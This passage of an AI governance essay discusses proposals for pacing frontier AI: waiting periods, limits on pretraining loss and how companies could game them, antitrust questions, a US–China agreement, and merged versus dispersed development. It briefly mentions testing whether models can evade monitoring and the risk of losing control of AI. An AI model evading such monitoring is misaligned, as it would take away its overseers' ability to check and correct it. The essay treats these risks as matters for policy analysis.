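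Bad values and coordination failure need different remedies. Bostrom considers extremely effective preventive policing as a remedy for bombs that are easy to make. It would stop people before they act, and might require watching everyone all the time. Policing individuals would not help with two governments that each fear a first strike by the other. They need an agreement and something strong enough to enforce it, so his other remedy is effective global governance. He accepts that both remedies could make a tyrant more powerful.

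Advanced AI could cause large-scale harm through both bad values and coordination failure. If a model lets a novice build a deadly virus, the danger is that someone with bad values will use it, and an agreement between the leading companies to slow down would at most delay that misuse. A race to superintelligence is a coordination failure, and guarding laboratories against terrorists won't slow it down.

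### Waiting periods and a ladder to a treaty

Most proposals for pacing assume that developers would accept a limit if it also applied to their rivals. Amodei's September plan has three steps, starting with outside evaluators, then common limits for companies in democratic countries, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. Amodei says the steps don't have to come strictly in order. It makes sense to start with evaluators, because without them nobody could check whether the other promises were being kept.

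In November Amodei outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the most advanced systems. The first three provide information, which would be enough for companies that need only reassurance. A company that preferred to race could publish an alarming risk assessment and carry on, but the last two parts would limit that company too.

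The speed limit is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days between training an advanced model and using it to help build a better one. It matters more as AI gets faster. Suppose the first new model takes 120 days to build, and each model halves the time needed for the next:

| Wait after each model | Days to build five models |
|---|---|
| None | 233 |
| 14 days (Anthropic's voluntary wait) | 289 |
| 60 days | 473 |
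| 90 days | 593 |

Without a wait, all the later models together would take no longer to develop than the first one. With a 90-day wait, a developer can't complete more than about four generations a year, however clever the models become. The calculation assumes that the developer makes no progress during the wait. In practice, the developer could keep using older models, so the wait would delay progress less.

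A waiting period helps only if developers use it to look for problems. An indifferent company could obey the law by leaving the model unused for 90 days, so the waiting period and the evaluators depend on each other to be effective.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

A common limit requires a common measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November, based on pretraining loss. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. If it gives probability *p* to the piece that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln *p*, and its overall loss is the average over a large body of text it hasn't seen. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss is 1.39. Perplexity expresses the same measurement as the number of equally likely options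 the model is in effect choosing between, which is 2 in the first case and 4 in the second.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He published OpenAI's figures as a first step, although he admitted that this gave competitors more information about the company's position.

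A limit on pretraining loss could start to bind within months. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the old rate, developers would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the best existing model's loss, but at the new rate they would reach it in under four months.

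The main objection is that reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal 2026) gives both losses as about 0.90, and adds that GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit of 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

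These comparisons come from Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, published on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool that has three drawbacks as a basis for limits. According to Lorica, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the delay to find better ways of training. Faisal takes Kaplan to mean that the limit would not work, but Kaplan makes the milder claim that a complete system would have to make up for the drawbacks.

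Companies could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it satisfies any limit. Auditors would spot that trick at once, but there may be subtler ones, and it may sometimes be unclear whether a change in training is a trick.

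A harder problem is what they call overhang. If companies may not train better models but can still look for better methods, they build up unused discoveries. A company that broke the agreement could then use them all at once. The gain from cheating therefore grows while the agreement lasts, and a limit that is easy to enforce at first may be hard to enforce a year later. In the enforcement example, if the gain rises from 2 to 6 and the penalty stays at 6, inspectors need a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat instead of 25 per cent.

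Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research into better pretraining methods. Someone would have to measure that research. Kahn reports that Anthropic did not let METR publish Anthropic's own assessment of its progress on fundamental algorithms. Even so, Larsen and colleagues support a limit on loss, because a delay is useful even if faster progress follows, and because companies could improve a rough standard later. They want a third party to judge compliance, and note that Pachocki doesn't name one.

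Companies also measure loss on different data, so their figures aren't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this matters little at first, because each company's figures show how fast it is progressing. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a single test for all the companies.

According to Faisal, Kaplan wants to measure the capability of finished models, test whether they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research, instead of setting a single limit. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed similar measures: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. Proposing the last measure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's refusal to let METR assess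 how it divided computing power between capability and safety.

A broader set of measures is harder to game but gives the parties more to argue about. METR found that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, even though it had close access. Two companies that both want to slow down can accept a rough measure, provided each can see that the other isn't exploiting it. If companies don't want to slow down, they can use the measure's flaws as a reason to wait for a better one.

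### Would an antitrust exemption license a cartel?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between rivals that limit what they offer customers, and an agreement to improve products more slowly looks like one. Nine days after Amodei's September essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown that could harm their paying subscribers.

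AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the companies from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both safety rules and exemptions (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

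Theory supports this suspicion. In the earlier example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms preferred joint pacing to racing once the yearly hazard was above 5 per cent. If competition is fiercer, with a rival's progress lowering a firm's profits at a rate of 0.29 instead of 0.2, that cutoff falls to 0.5 per cent. The firms then want to slow down even when the danger is small, because pacing stops each from eroding the other's profits. An agreement to pace can therefore serve safety, profit or both, and the companies' enthusiasm for it doesn't show which.

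*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that critics also worry a slowdown would strengthen the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up. Whether it would depends on the kind of limit. Smaller companies can close the gap if only the most advanced models have to wait, but if every developer needs a team of auditors, the largest companies can pay for them more easily than a company with thirty employees.

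The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a group of antitrust experts. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought government guidance would help, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular agreement. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, because the major developers had already shown that they don't act on incentives to protect the public.

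The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. This seems more plausible for sharing test results than for agreeing on a pace of development. One of the Chamber's experts cites a Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that forbade its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but in 1978 the Court refused to accept public safety as a defence for suppressing competition. Companies that defended a slowdown only by saying it might save lives could face the same difficulty.

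A law that sets the limit itself would avoid most of this. Companies wouldn't have to agree on anything, and officials who answer to voters would choose the speed. If Congress won't pass one, a narrow approval would be safer than a broad exemption. It could cover only a stated limit on the most capable models, expire after a year, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and require an outside evaluator to attend the companies' meetings. It would give trapped companies what they say they need and be much less useful to a cartel.

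### An agreement that China would accept

A domestic limit can last only as long as the American lead unless China slows down too. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than that lead. He would pause AI research at once, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it. He would therefore start by treating China as a possible partner in a stag hunt, and change the plan if the evidence suggested it wasn't one.

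*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a group of countries that would cap the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while letting people keep the AI applications they already have. Much of the proposal concerns verification, because the two governments don't trust each other. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then broke it.

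Verification isn't enough if one side prefers racing to the deal on offer. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Suppose China thinks racing gives it a one in four chance of a victory worth 10, or 2.5 on average. It will turn down a deal worth 2. The United States could offer a deal worth 3 by letting China catch up to a shared limit, or it could make racing less attractive by threatening to restrict trade. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to use that threat. If the threat cut the value of racing to 1.5, China would take the original deal.

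A threat of this kind suits an ambitious rival better than a frightened one, which may see it as proof that the United States wants to dominate. Offering better terms is less suited to an ambitious rival, because it would help that rival catch up. Amodei leans towards pressure, since he wants to keep the export controls while negotiating.

More modest steps don't depend on knowing what China wants. The Center for American Progress recommended that the two governments use their September talks to discuss losing control of AI and how to moderate its speed, without expecting a treaty. The think tank IFP wants them to develop guidelines together and prepare ways to verify compliance. Amodei says the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it wouldn't slow either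 side down.

### Ending the race or spreading the power

The most direct way to end a race between AI developers is to leave only one. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. Governments could go further and merge all the leading projects into one. A single project has no competitors pressing it to hurry, but the outcome then depends on the values of the people who control it and of the system they build. If power stays spread among many developers, rivals can resist one with bad values, but the race continues.

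Suppose four racing developers face a 20 per cent risk of losing control of AI and a 1 per cent risk that one of them seizes power, for a total risk of about 21 per cent. Suppose also that a single project, which can take its time, has only a 5 per cent risk of losing control. The single project is safer if the chance that its leaders would abuse their power is below about 17 per cent. If that chance is 10 per cent, the project's total risk is 14.5 per cent, but if it is 25 per cent, the total is almost 29 per cent. Nobody can estimate these numbers well, and the people most eager to run a single project may be the ones who would make an abuse of power more likely.

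Spreading power protects people from someone who wants to rule, because others can resist him, but not from someone who only wants to destroy. If a system can help its owner start a pandemic and each owner has a 1 per cent chance of using it that way, the risk that at least one will do so is about 4 per cent with four owners and 63 per cent with a hundred. So the argument for spreading AI widely holds for abilities that people can defend against, but not for those that let one person do irreversible harm.

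A joint project with several owners could ease the conflict. Suppose five governments run it and three must approve any dangerous use. If each government has a 10 per cent chance of coming under leaders who would abuse the project, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least three have such leaders at once is just under 1 per cent. The chances wouldn't be fully independent, since one crisis could bring bad leaders to power in several countries. The five governments could also agree to dominate everyone else, which would be a very large externality.

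Governments tried something similar in 1946, when the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. The United States would give up its bombs once the authority was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. Each side's proposed order would have left the other exposed in the meantime. An AI project would face the same problem unless the partners joined in small steps, each safe enough to take even if the next never came.

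### Acting before the diagnosis is settled

A policy that works only if the diagnosis is right can be a worse choice than one that prevents less harm at best but works either way. For example, a plan based on mutual trust might prevent 80 per cent of the harm if AI companies are trapped but none if they are unwilling to slow down, while a law with inspections and penalties might prevent 50 per cent in either case. With these figures, the trust-based plan prevents more harm on average only if the chance that the companies are trapped is above 62.5 per cent.

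Evaluators with broad access are useful whether the cause is a coordination failure or bad values. They can reassure a company that wants to slow down that its rivals have done so, and they can catch a company that doesn't want to slow down and hasn't. They need the right to see how a company divides its computing power, and to tell a regulator what they can't tell the public. Keeping those details confidential would also limit how much a rival could learn from their reports.

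Protecting model weights from theft keeps them from terrorists and from governments that would misuse them. It also helps a cautious developer slow down, because rivals can't use stolen weights to overtake it. But tight security can also help a developer hide a secret project, so developers should give evaluators inside access.

Governments and companies can also prepare to halt AI training before they agree on whether to halt it. They would need to know where the large stocks of AI chips are, how to confirm that a data centre has stopped a training run, and who has the authority to order the halt. These preparations make an agreement possible at short notice if the race is a stag hunt, and they also help a government use the law to stop a developer that turns out to be reckless. A government with bad values could misuse them, for instance by shutting down a political opponent's company,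 so a court should have to approve each order in advance or, in an emergency, review it within days.
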